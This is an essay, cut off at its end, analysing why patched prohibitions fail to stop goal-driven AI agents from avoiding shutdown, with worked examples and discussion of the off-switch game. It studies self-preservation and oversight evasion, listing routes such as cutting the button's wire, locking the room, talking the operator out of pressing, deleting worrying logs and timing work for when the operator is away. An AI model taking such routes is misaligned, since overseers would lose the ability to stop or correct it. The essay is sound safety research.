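# The nearest unblocked strategy problem for patched shutdown incentives

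## The shutdown problem and the practice of patching

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that stops when authorized people tell it to, does not interfere with their ability to tell it, and otherwise does its job well. Most software does not raise this problem. A program that sorts files, for example, has no model of its user and no means of keeping the user from closing it. The problem arises with agents that pursue a goal over many steps, have information about their own off switch, and can affect whether anyone uses it. Such an agent may achieve its goal better if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to interfere with shutdown.

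Designers can forbid or penalize interfering with shutdown, but they have to specify what counts as interference, and they can only specify what they have thought of. An agent that searches for the best available act may then choose a similar act that the rule doesn't cover. AI alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

Much of the work on this subject is theory about agents more capable than today's, but some evidence now comes from real systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and asked seven current language models to respond. No model complied fully in every scenario, but overall non-compliance was low, between 0.8% and 3.6% depending on the set of tasks.

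### Why continued operation serves most goals

Most of the theory starts from an idealized agent, the expected-utility maximizer. Its utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better fulfil its goal. For each act it could take, the agent estimates how likely each outcome is, multiplies that likelihood by the outcome's number, and adds up the results to get the act's expected utility. It then takes the act with the highest expected utility. Real systems match this description only roughly. The looser term "optimizer" covers any system that searches among possible acts for the one that scores highest by some criterion.

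In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to a robot whose utility function counts games of chess won. The robot can play no more chess if someone unplugs it, so that future scores very low and preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal, even if the robot has no fear of death. Stuart Russell gave a similar example in *Scientific American* of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it has been switched off.

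Suppose the coffee robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If it goes straight for the coffee, the press probability (the chance, as the agent sees it, that someone will press the shutdown button after a given act) is 10%. If nobody presses the button, the robot succeeds 95% of the time, so this plan has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Disabling the button first takes a little time and lowers the success rate to 94%, but it reduces the press probability to zero. That plan has an expected utility of 0.94, so the robot disables the button. The same result tends to hold for almost any other goal that the agent can advance only while running.

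Agents need not always resist shutdown. Omohundro describes self-protection as a "drive", a tendency that holds unless something in the agent's goals contradicts it, and critics have asked how often something would. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that an agent may have several final goals, and that respect for human preferences could be among them. Survival can help with one goal without helping with the whole set. Thorstad is right about the logic. The chess robot example shows that a reason to resist exists, but whether the agent acts on it depends on what its other goals are and how much they weigh. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument for resistance holds for an agent that treats its goal as settled, but can reverse for an agent that does not. If a person's attempt to stop the agent is evidence about what the agent should be doing, the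 agent may gain by allowing it, which is the idea behind a model known as the off-switch game.

### What a solution has to do

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. They set up the shutdown problem as a small test case for this property. Shutting a system down is about the crudest correction there is, so it makes a good first exercise. Yudkowsky and Armstrong also supplied the name of the patching problem and a much simpler illustration of it.

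In their model the programmers have a utility function for the agent's ordinary work, written U_N, which may contain mistakes. They want to turn it into a function U that also handles the button properly. Soares and colleagues ask for at least five things:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about the press in some other way.
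4. U must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is a program or agent that the first agent creates or directs, and that may keep running when the first one stops.)
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

The need for the third condition becomes clear when one tries to satisfy the first by rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is too large, an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers will press it. The fifth condition rules out an agent that is safe only because it does nothing. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions.

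In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives a shorter statement of the task, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Thornley includes competence because, if the only agents that shut down reliably are useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that don't. This statement leaves out subagents, but Thornley later discusses how an agent might get round a rule against blocking the button, for example by creating versions of itself that do not respond to it.

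The shutdown button is best understood as any channel through which authorized people can order the agent to stop, such as a power switch or a typed command. Soares and colleagues say they do not expect to attach a physical button to a real agent, and Thorstad replaces the button with a shutdown request of any kind.

A route is an act or plan by which an agent makes an effective shutdown less likely. Soares and colleagues mention disabling the shutdown code, physically keeping people from the button, manipulating the programmers into not pressing it, and building new agents that have no button. Thornley adds hiding behavior that people would object to, making promises or threats, enlisting other agents, and setting up a decoy button. The word "effective" matters because the original agent can stop when people press the button while new agents it has built carry on its work elsewhere.

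A patch, finally, is a prohibition or penalty that designers add to block one known route, or one known kind of route.

### Removing an act and pricing it

Every formal model of an agent includes an option set, the acts the agent can choose from in the model. Of the two sorts of patch, a prohibition removes an act from the option set, while a penalty keeps the act in the set but lowers its score.

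In the coffee example, disabling the switch gained the robot 0.94 − 0.855, or 0.085, so the robot goes straight for the coffee only if the penalty for disabling the switch is larger than that. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 0.3 to be safe, which lowers the value of disabling the switch to 0.64. Later the owner becomes suspicious, and the robot raises its estimate of the press probability from 10% to 50%. The value of going straight for the coffee falls to 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, so disabling the switch, still worth 0.64, is the better plan again. The penalty therefore fails when a press is likely, which is when people most need the button to work.

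Thornley has a related worry about agents trained to dislike tampering with the button. The aversion might be strong enough in training but too weak in deployment, when the agent finds a chance to achieve its goals far more fully than before. Making the penalty enormous to prevent this could make the agent too cautious. If the coffee is worth 1 to the coffee robot and the penalty is 1,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of incurring the penalty cancels out the value of the coffee, and the robot may refuse to walk past the switch at all.

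A prohibition can't be outweighed in this way, since no amount of coffee restores an act that has been removed from the option set. But prohibitions and penalties both apply only to the acts they describe. Suppose the robot can also lock the door of the room where the owner keeps the button, a plan worth 0.93 that nobody thought to mention. It will lock the door whether the designers forbid disabling the switch, penalize it by 0.3, or penalize it by 1,000.

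Developers and researchers use both sorts today. One technique for preventing unwanted acts directly is shielding, in which a separate check monitors an agent and restricts its actions. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose the softer alternative of lowering the agent's learned reward around behavior that users or automated verifiers have flagged. They acknowledge that changing the reward is weaker and less immediate than a runtime check, but it takes fewer resources when the check would need a simulator or a human reviewer every time.

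Anthropic's constitution for its language model Claude includes a short list of prohibitions, called hard constraints, on some especially high-stakes behaviors. Elsewhere, Anthropic prefers to rely on broad principles, partly because rules can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. A language model can still produce text that a hard constraint forbids, and how firmly the constraint holds depends on the model's training.

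### Where the idea came from

An early form of the patching argument was about self-improvement. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, considers how to keep an intelligent system from rewriting itself. Designers could put barriers around its machine code, but if a rewrite would serve the system's goals, the barriers are one more problem for it to solve. If they instead gave the system a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build proxy agents to run the improved computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there. Omohundro said that "you can try and whack all the moles", but that the task looked hopeless.

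Soares and colleagues applied the argument to shutdown. They considered and rejected what they called an obvious proposal, which was to add explicit penalties to the utility function for deception and manipulation, blocking access to the button, constructing agents without buttons, and so on. Their example for deception was an agent that maximizes U and believes that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*. If the programmers find out, they may change its goal, which would be a loss by the standards of U. The agent therefore has an incentive to make them believe that U and U* are the same. A penalty for deception doesn't remove this incentive. Soares and colleagues wrote that it "merely incentivizes the agent to search for exotic ways" of influencing what the programmers believe without meeting the definition of deception.

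They had a further objection, which applies even if the penalties work. They thought it a mistake to build an agent that searches for ways around its makers' rules, even if one expects the search to fail, because it will harm the makers if it succeeds. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, which nobody would do. The whole argument is informal and takes up a few paragraphs of the paper. The paper's theorems concern another approach, which tries to make the agent indifferent to the button.

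The general name comes from Yudkowsky. Arbital's explanatory article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the pattern in abstract terms. Some criterion ranks X as the best option, and the designers add a penalty P that they think excludes X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. In the article's main example, an AI has the goal of making people happy, and its programmers penalize giving them heroin, then cocaine, then one substitute after another. "Nearest" is slightly misleading for shutdown, because locking a door and persuading the owner are very different acts, yet the robot can choose either if it scores higher than leaving the button alone.

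The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied on the same page that the mechanism seemed basically sound but that the worry might be misdirected. Christiano thought nobody reasonable would build a system to maximize some quantity minus an ad hoc penalty for the bad solutions, because such a design looks doomed. That may well be true of the most capable systems. However, Malomgré and Simoens use a fairly close design, which adds local suppressions to a learned reward, so the practice continues.

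*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a short post by Armstrong, illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a patch that forbids breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one. They add a patch for blue vases, then for red, then for mauve-turquoise, then for black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong explains that the robot did the unwanted thing because it scored well, so similar acts probably score well too. Ideally, the robot would infer from the first few patches that it shouldn't break vases, and Armstrong asks whether a system could learn general rules this way.

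Shutdown avoidance is harder to patch than vase-breaking because an agent that avoids shutdown gains from the behavior its designers are trying to prevent. The vase robot gains from rushing and breaks vases only because they are in its way, so it may lose very little by going around them. After every patch, the agent avoiding shutdown can still get its gain by any route the patch does not cover.

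Formal work on shutdown tends to give the agent few options. The agent in Thornley's first theorem has three: Leave, Prevent and Cause. If it leaves the button alone, the button is pressed with some probability g. Prevent lowers that probability and Cause raises it. The decoy buttons, the threats and the unresponsive copies all count as Prevent. Such simplification is normal in mathematics, and a proof would be hard to get without it. But the theorist's option set, like the designer's list of patches, can omit an act that the agent could take. It remains unclear whether a list of blocked acts can ever be enough, and how much a proof about shutdown is worth if its agent has only three options.

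## Why blocking one route leads to the next

Whether a list of blocked acts can ever be enough depends on what sends an agent around the list. The usual argument has four premises:

1. The agent does better by its own goal if it avoids shutdown, even after paying for the means.
2. It chooses acts by their consequences, and it searches widely enough to find acts that score well.
3. Its domain is rich, so that for any route on the designers' list some unlisted act has nearly the same effect.
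4. A patch blocks an act but leaves the gain from avoiding shutdown in place.

If all four hold, an agent that loses its best route moves to the next best, and keeps moving until nothing it can find beats leaving the button alone.

Yudkowsky gives three preconditions in the Arbital article: the search by consequences, the rich domain, and the AI's lack of an exact account of what its designers value in that domain. Chess programs have such an account. No human player can identify the winning move in every position, but a programmer can define exactly which final positions count as a win, so nobody has to keep patching the program's idea of good play. For shutdown, an exact account would be a goal that already contained everything people want about the button. An agent with that goal would gain nothing by going around a list, so its designers wouldn't need one.

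### A worked example

Suppose a task is worth 100 to an agent if the agent keeps running and 0 if people stop it. If the agent complies, meaning it leaves the shutdown button alone, people press the button with probability 0.5, so complying has an expected value of 50. The agent also knows four routes. Using any of them reduces its payoff by some amount, whether or not anyone presses the button.

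| Act | Press probability | Cost | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| A: cut the button's wire | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| B: lock the room with the button in it | 0.05 | 3 | 92 |
| C: talk the operator out of pressing | 0.1 | 6 | 84 |
| D: delete logs that might worry the operator | 0.4 | 15 | 45 |

The agent first cuts the wire (A). If the designers forbid that, it locks the room (B), because removing A from the options doesn't change the value of B. Thornley calls the general condition Option Set Independence, which means that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If the designers also forbid locking the room, the agent talks to the operator (C). If they forbid that too, the agent complies, because compliance is the best option left. The designers never have to forbid the fourth route (D), because it is worth less to the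 agent than compliance.

Later the agent discovers route E, which is to schedule its work for when the operator is usually away. This subtracts 5 from the agent's payoff and lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. The route is therefore worth 85, and the agent stops complying.

Patching therefore succeeds only if the designers block every route worth more to the agent than compliance. They can ignore the rest. Let V be the value of the task, g the probability that the button is pressed if the agent complies, f the probability that it is pressed if the agent takes the route, and c the value the agent loses by taking the route. The route beats compliance when c is less than (g − f) × V. For D, (g − f) × V = 0.1 × 100 = 10 and c is 15, so D does not beat compliance.

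Under the formula, a complete list can also become incomplete without anyone discovering a new act. If operators become more watchful and g rises to 0.6, compliance falls to 40 and D is worth more, at 45, assuming that deleting the logs still holds the press probability at 0.4. If the task is worth 200 instead of 100, D is worth 105 and compliance 100. If the agent gets better at deleting logs and the cost falls to 9, D is worth 51 and compliance 50. A more capable agent will probably get more valuable tasks and find most routes easier, so its designers need a longer list even if its options stay the same.

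The losses involved in taking another route may not deter an agent. Thornley's Third Theorem shows that an agent with complete and consistent preferences and even minimal patience will in some cases accept a worse result now to prevent or cause a button press later. A more patient agent will accept a larger loss, and patience is also much of what makes an agent useful on long tasks.

The patches help the operators by very uneven amounts. The chance that the button gets pressed rises from 0 to 5% with the first patch, to 10% with the second and to 50% with the third. It falls back to 10% when the agent discovers route E. Between the third patch and that discovery, the agent behaves well, and observers can't tell from its behavior whether the list is complete or the agent hasn't thought of E yet. Arbital's story about the AI that wants to make people happy follows the same pattern. After each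 patch the AI goes back to being harmless and helpful, until it becomes smart enough to think of another option.

Like the coffee robot, the agent still chooses A if the penalty on it is small, and a penalty above 7 only makes it switch to B. The designers have to penalize A by more than 49, B by more than 42 and C by more than 34 to get compliance, and E has no penalty until somebody thinks of it. The penalties in Arbital's story are 100 each, which would be more than enough for this task. They would be too small for a task worth 1,000 with the other numbers unchanged, since cutting the wire would still be worth 899 after the penalty and compliance only 500.

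### How rich the domain has to be

Yudkowsky contrasts rich domains with tic-tac-toe. If designers want an agent never to play in the center, there are only eight other squares, so they can check all eight and be sure that none works almost like the center while falling outside the definition of "center".

An agent with internet access or a robot body may have routes its designers did not anticipate. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that varies and selects candidate designs) to evolve an oscillator. One of the solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby personal computers. The algorithm had no understanding of radio and no intention of using it. It kept whatever scored well, and there were more physical ways to score well than the engineers had in mind.

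Premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs, because an unlisted act doesn't have to be nearly as good as the blocked one. In the worked example, a route that removes all risk of a press can waste almost half the value of the task and still beat compliance. The more likely shutdown is, the more value a route can waste and still be worth taking. If the press probability under compliance were 0.02, compliance would be worth 98, only A would beat it, and a single patch would be enough. So short lists can work in a rich domain when people rarely want to stop the agent, but they fail once people start wanting to.

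Premise 4 corresponds precisely to Soares and colleagues' first theorem, which concerns an agent that receives a fixed payoff for shutting down when told to. They prove that if this payoff is below a certain threshold, the agent will prefer an act that sacrifices some utility but makes the press less likely. For cutting the wire, their formula gives a threshold of 98. The agent in the example gets 0 when people stop it, so its gain from preventing the press is nearly as large as it could be, and forbidding A, B and C doesn't reduce that gain. Raising the payoff would reduce it, but designs that remove the gain this way have their own difficulties.

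### What "nearest" means

The agent in the worked example goes from cutting a wire to locking a room to having a conversation because 99, 92 and 84 are the highest values available at each stage. It never compares acts for resemblance. Descriptions of the problem often suggest that the agent will pick something similar to the blocked act. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, for example, Armstrong describes a strategy as close as possible to the banned one and very similar in form. But the argument about patches only requires "nearest" to mean next in value, so a patch fails even if the next-best act is nothing like the blocked one.

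Armstrong expects an agent's next strategy to resemble the blocked one because actions similar to a high-scoring action probably score well too. This is true where small changes to an action make small changes to its result. For example, if a rule forbids cutting the shutdown button's wire at the button, cutting it a meter along the wall works just as well. But the reasoning doesn't hold everywhere, since cutting the wire of a lamp beside the button is almost the same movement and gains the agent nothing.

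The two senses also tend to coincide when the patch is narrow, as tax rules often are. Arbital gives the example of people and firms who expect no penalty for obeying the letter of a law while ignoring its spirit. After lawmakers ban a profitable practice, the replacement is very often a similar practice that falls just outside the law's wording. The two senses also coincide when the search moves in small steps, as a genetic algorithm does, because it reaches designs similar to its current best one first.

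As the list of patches grows, the substitutes probably resemble the original act less, because the patches remove the close substitutes first and leave high-scoring acts that are less similar. In the happiness story, the first substitutes are other drugs. After several more patches, the AI considers paying people to administer heroin, then running an advertising campaign, and finally altering brains so that they produce the opiates themselves. A designer who looks only for acts that resemble A will ban every way of cutting the wire but miss the conversation with the operator. It would be better to ask what else could lower the press probability with as little effort.

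### Whether the search is already a fault

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives a fuller argument for the claim by Soares and colleagues that even a hopeless search for ways around the rules is a design fault. Everything that happens inside the computer happens because of code the designers wrote, or code that their code wrote. If some of that code looks for ways to hurt them, they have chosen to run it, and at best it wastes computing power. If they plan to keep an AI off the internet by letting it search for a connection and find none, they have to think of every route it could find, and even if they did, they would have trouble knowing it. The AI might, for instance, vary its memory accesses so that the hardware gives off mobile-phone signals. That trick is already known, but the worry is about tricks nobody has thought of.

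Barriers still serve as fallbacks in this view. Engineers build a concrete containment shell around a reactor even though they don't expect the core to melt. Likewise, designers should keep an unfinished AI off the internet, but if it ever tries to connect, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to avoid running the harmful search at all. Designers can align the AI well enough in a domain that they would be content for its search to succeed, or they can keep it from thinking about that domain.

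Small risks add up over repeated tasks, which is a good reason to take the claim seriously. Suppose the patches are strong enough that the agent has only a 1% chance of finding a route the designers missed on any given task. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance that it finds at least one is about 63%. An agent that never looks for such routes doesn't accumulate this risk. But this doesn't show that every such search is a fault, because the calculation assumes that the search has some chance of success. In a domain as small as tic-tac-toe, where the designers can check every option, a search that can't succeed only wastes a little time.

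Taken literally, the rule also forbids too much. Security testers search for ways to break into systems, and hope to find them, because the results go to somebody who will fix the holes. Any planner also has to consider bad acts in order to reject them. A delivery robot does nothing wrong if it considers driving through a playground and rejects the plan because it scores terribly. The trouble in the worked example is that cutting the wire scores 99 and only a filter stops the agent from doing it. The complaint is sound if it is about the criterion the agent searches by, but it then comes close to restating premise 4.

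It's much less clear that designers can act on the principle. Arbital concedes that searches people want tend to contain searches they don't want. A smart enough coffee robot's search for ways to fetch coffee includes a search for ways to stay switched on, and attempts to cut out that part tend to move it elsewhere. If the designers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it will still want the button left unpressed. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it will prefer that people not want the button pressed. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may build a subagent to get the coffee anyway. Keeping the AI from thinking about the button is also hard, because a good model of the world will tend to include the button. Until someone solves this, designers can use the principle to decide which kind of safety to prefer, but they will still need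 the fallbacks.

### Whether the agent gains from staying on

The objection that philosophers have discussed most concerns premise 1. Thorstad argues that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. This challenges the standard argument's step from "self-preservation helps with a wide range of final goals" to "agents with those goals are likely to pursue it". That step requires a claim about sets of goals and some account of how the agent weighs the goals in a set when they conflict.

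Thorstad illustrates the gap with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to, because its preference is different once someone has asked. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep working before anyone asks it to stop, and prefer to stop once someone has.

Suppose the agent in the worked example has a second goal, respect for the operator's control of the button, which adds r to the value of compliance. With r at 40, compliance is worth 90. Cutting the wire and locking the room are still worth more, but persuading the operator and rescheduling the work are not. If r is above 49, the agent complies. Self-preservation alone doesn't determine whether r is 5 or 500, so anyone predicting resistance has to assume something about r. The second goal also has an advantage over a list of penalties because it counts against routes nobody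 has listed, provided the agent recognizes them as disrespectful.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes the same premise by arguing that something valuable to have may not be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their projects, yet few people try to become one, since the attempt takes time and usually fails. Gallow then supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose acts that promote its own survival. One example is an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving itself would only delay the delivery. The same is true in the worked example if the task is short. With a press probability of 0.005, compliance is worth 99.5, and even cutting the wire isn't worth the effort.

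Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the premise against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. In a general model of sequential choices, Tarsney also gives the agent randomly generated goals and concludes that power is useful for achieving most of them. Staying alive is a form of power in this sense. But it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants, so the result may predict little about what the agent will do. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

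Random goals are an odd model of an agent built to do a job. *The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some period, shutting it down early logically reduces how fully it achieves the goal, whatever the distribution of possible goals. This restores the gain for long tasks, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, whose agent can lose something on the task and more than make up for it on another goal.

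The best reply to Thorstad starts from the proviso about what the agent recognizes as disrespectful. Suppose r is 60, which ought to be plenty, but the agent doesn't think it disrespectful to talk the operator out of pressing the button. The agent then gets the 60 for that route too, which makes it worth 144, against 110 for compliance, so the agent chooses it. The second goal has blocked A and B and sent the agent to C, as a patch would have done. A goal protects the button only if it blocks the subtle routes as well as the crude ones, and caring about people in general might not be enough.

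*The Veto Variable* argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare often doesn't block every route to avoiding shutdown. Such a goal rules out getting rid of humanity, but not making the overseers dependent on the system or influencing them so that they never use their power to stop it. The goal may also give the overseers' own welfare little weight. If it counts the welfare of eight billion people equally and only a thousand of them hold the override, manipulation that wiped out the whole welfare of those thousand would lower the total by about one part in eight million, so a small gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss.

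The paper states exceptions to that result. The result fails if losing control of the system harms everyone subject to it and the goal counts that harm, or if the goal absolutely forbids manipulating even one person. It also fails if overseers would hardly ever intervene, because the agent then has too little to gain by avoiding intervention, or if the agent expects overseers to catch its mistakes, since an override that improves the work is worth keeping. The paper also notes that knowing an incentive exists, without knowing its size, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

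So premise 1 can be true even of an agent with good final goals. Thorstad's objection is strong against its own target, the forecast that agents will resist shutdown even when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would also wreck many of the agent's other goals. The objection is less reassuring to a designer who has just caught an agent cutting the wire. In that situation, the gain evidently outweighed whatever else the agent cared about, and the designer has to decide whether forbidding wire-cutting will help.

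### Agents that search less

Premise 2 is false for many existing systems. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games. People can easily shut it down because it has no information that anyone could do so and no means of preventing it.

Some agents fall between MuZero and an ideal optimizer because they search, but not very hard. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a worthwhile route around the button. An agent that looks at ten random plans has about a 1% chance of seeing one, while an agent that looks at ten thousand is almost certain to. Weak search therefore offers real protection only while it stays weak, and developers have commercial reasons to improve it. It also doesn't guarantee that patches will work on the routes the agent does find. Arbital describes an early chess program that searches badly and keeps throwing its queen onto the right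 edge of the board for some strange reason. Forbidding that move may only lead the program to throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

Another way to limit an agent is to have it accept any plan that reaches some threshold instead of looking for the best. Suppose the threshold is 45 and the agent picks at random among the acts that reach it. Before any patches, all five acts in the table qualify, so the agent complies one time in five. Forbidding A, B and C in turn raises this to one in four, one in three and then one in two. Each patch helps, whereas a maximizer doesn't comply at all until the last valuable route is forbidden. But the designers now have to worry about the agent deleting the logs, which a maximizer would never do.

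With a threshold of 80, compliance isn't good enough, so the agent has no acceptable plan after the designers forbid A, B and C. If it responds by searching further, it may find E. There is also some theoretical reason to doubt that settling for less removes the tendency altogether. *The Veto Variable* summarizes a 2022 result by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, who showed that the tendency to keep options open extends beyond perfect optimizers to a broad class of decision rules. The result applies to most of the goals one could give such an agent and doesn't establish what any particular agent will do.

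In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggested that the real question dividing him and Christiano was whether advanced agents would be consequentialists, or would take the maximum of anything over a rich space. Yudkowsky thought they would. He expected Christiano to disagree and point to approval agents, which choose acts by whether an overseer would approve of them. Yudkowsky thought these agents would probably also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design in detail.

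How an agent that settles for "good enough" behaves depends largely on the threshold its owner sets. If the owner wants the task done nine times in ten, the threshold is about 90, and no compliant plan can reach it when the press probability is 0.5. When the press probability is 0.05, compliance is worth 95, so an agent that considers the compliant plan first has no reason to look further.

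## The off-switch game and the options it leaves out

So far, the agent has treated the shutdown button as a hazard that cuts its work short with some probability. But people usually press such a button for a reason, and an agent that wants what they want can learn from the press. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. The agent in the model leaves its off switch alone because it expects to do better that way, so nobody has to list the routes around the switch and forbid them. Russell, a co-author, has since treated the result as an important step towards provably beneficial AI.

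### Act, defer or switch off

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for the human. The action's value to her, U, may be negative. She knows U, but she can't write down her preferences completely, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot tries to get as much value for her as it can. Researchers call models of this kind assistance games, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

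The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can defer by proposing an action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

| Robot's choice | She presses the switch | She lets the robot continue |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer by Δ, the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better alternative:

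Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot continue when the act is worth U to her.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4, or 2, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. Δ is therefore 4, and the robot defers.

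Their first theorem shows that when the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. Deferring beats acting at once by the expected loss from bad acts, which is 4 in the example, and beats switching off by the expected benefit of good acts, which is 6. Δ is the smaller of these two margins. Even a robot that was 99% sure the act was worth +10, and gave the other 1% to −10, would gain by deferring, since acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9.

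Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information. Someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. The human's decision is free evidence about whether U is positive or negative.

The argument depends on the connection between the press and the value of the act. Suppose that the switch goes off at random 40% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, which is less than the 2 from acting. The rational human also presses the switch 40% of the time, but deferring to that human is worth 6. The coffee robot gained by disabling its switch because it assumed that presses were unrelated to the value of its act.

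### People who press the switch by mistake

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car whose only passenger is a small child on the way to preschool. The car shouldn't let the child switch it off, because it has good information about what it should do and the child wouldn't understand a fault in its driving.

To study less extreme cases, "The Off-Switch Game" uses a human who errs more often when less is at stake. The probability that she lets the robot continue is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the act's value to her and a larger β means worse judgment. If she errs 10% of the time when the act is worth +10 or −10, the formula gives an error rate of about 45% when the stakes are 1 and about 0.1% when they are 30. This assumption is convenient, but people may judge important plans worse than small ones because important plans are often complicated.

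Their second theorem applies when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the rate at which she becomes more willing to allow an act as its value rises. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because her presses of the off switch aren't random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if they were random. So the robot defers if it is uncertain enough and she is reliable enough.

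*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for the value of deferring that works for any belief and any pattern of errors. It adds the value of the good acts that the human correctly allows to the (negative) value of the bad acts that she wrongly allows. If she errs 10% of the time in the example, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10, or 5.0. Acting is still worth 2, so the robot defers as long as her error rate is below 40%, which is also the probability it assigns to the act being bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting, it defers only while it thinks she is less likely to err than the act is to be bad.

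Some apparent errors may come from how designers ask the question. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes she can rank everything will judge her irrational. They also prove that when a person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what she wants. A system that makes a single best prediction doesn't do this.

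*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of error can stop a confident robot from deferring. In its example, a robot called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely for how much the booking is worth to her. Booking at once then has an expected value of 10, and asking her first has an expected value of 18. In another version, the range is −10 to 90, and the expected values are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking. Rob should book without asking if Alice's answer would mislead Rob more than about 31% of the time in the first version, or more than about 1.2% of the time in the second.

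Alice's answer could mislead Rob because of a poor connection, or because she is lying to him or to herself. Designers might try to build a robot that can't consider this possibility, but Neth doubts that anyone would deploy it for important work, which often requires an accurate model of human psychology. Freedman and Gleave (2022) add in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that a robot with mistaken faith in human judgment would learn the wrong lesson whenever someone accidentally approved a harmful plan.

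Neth drops two further assumptions. The theorem about free information requires an agent that maximizes expected utility. Under some alternative decision theories, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case, an agent should sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent will at best approximate it. An agent that allows for the possibility that it will update incorrectly can sometimes do better by refusing free information.

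Neth argues that even if robots deferred nearly all the time, one failure may be enough if the act is irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot with sensible beliefs is arguably right to ignore an unreliable answer, but its designers would first have to give it sensible beliefs about human preferences. That is probably as hard as writing down the correct goal, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

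Deferring to Alice also differs from learning from her, because a robot that defers must obey her answer. A robot can therefore value information about what people want and still have no reason to let them stop it. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time in the second version. Asking and obeying is then worth slightly less than 40. Asking and then doing whatever seems best is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel regardless of her answer.

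### The missing option

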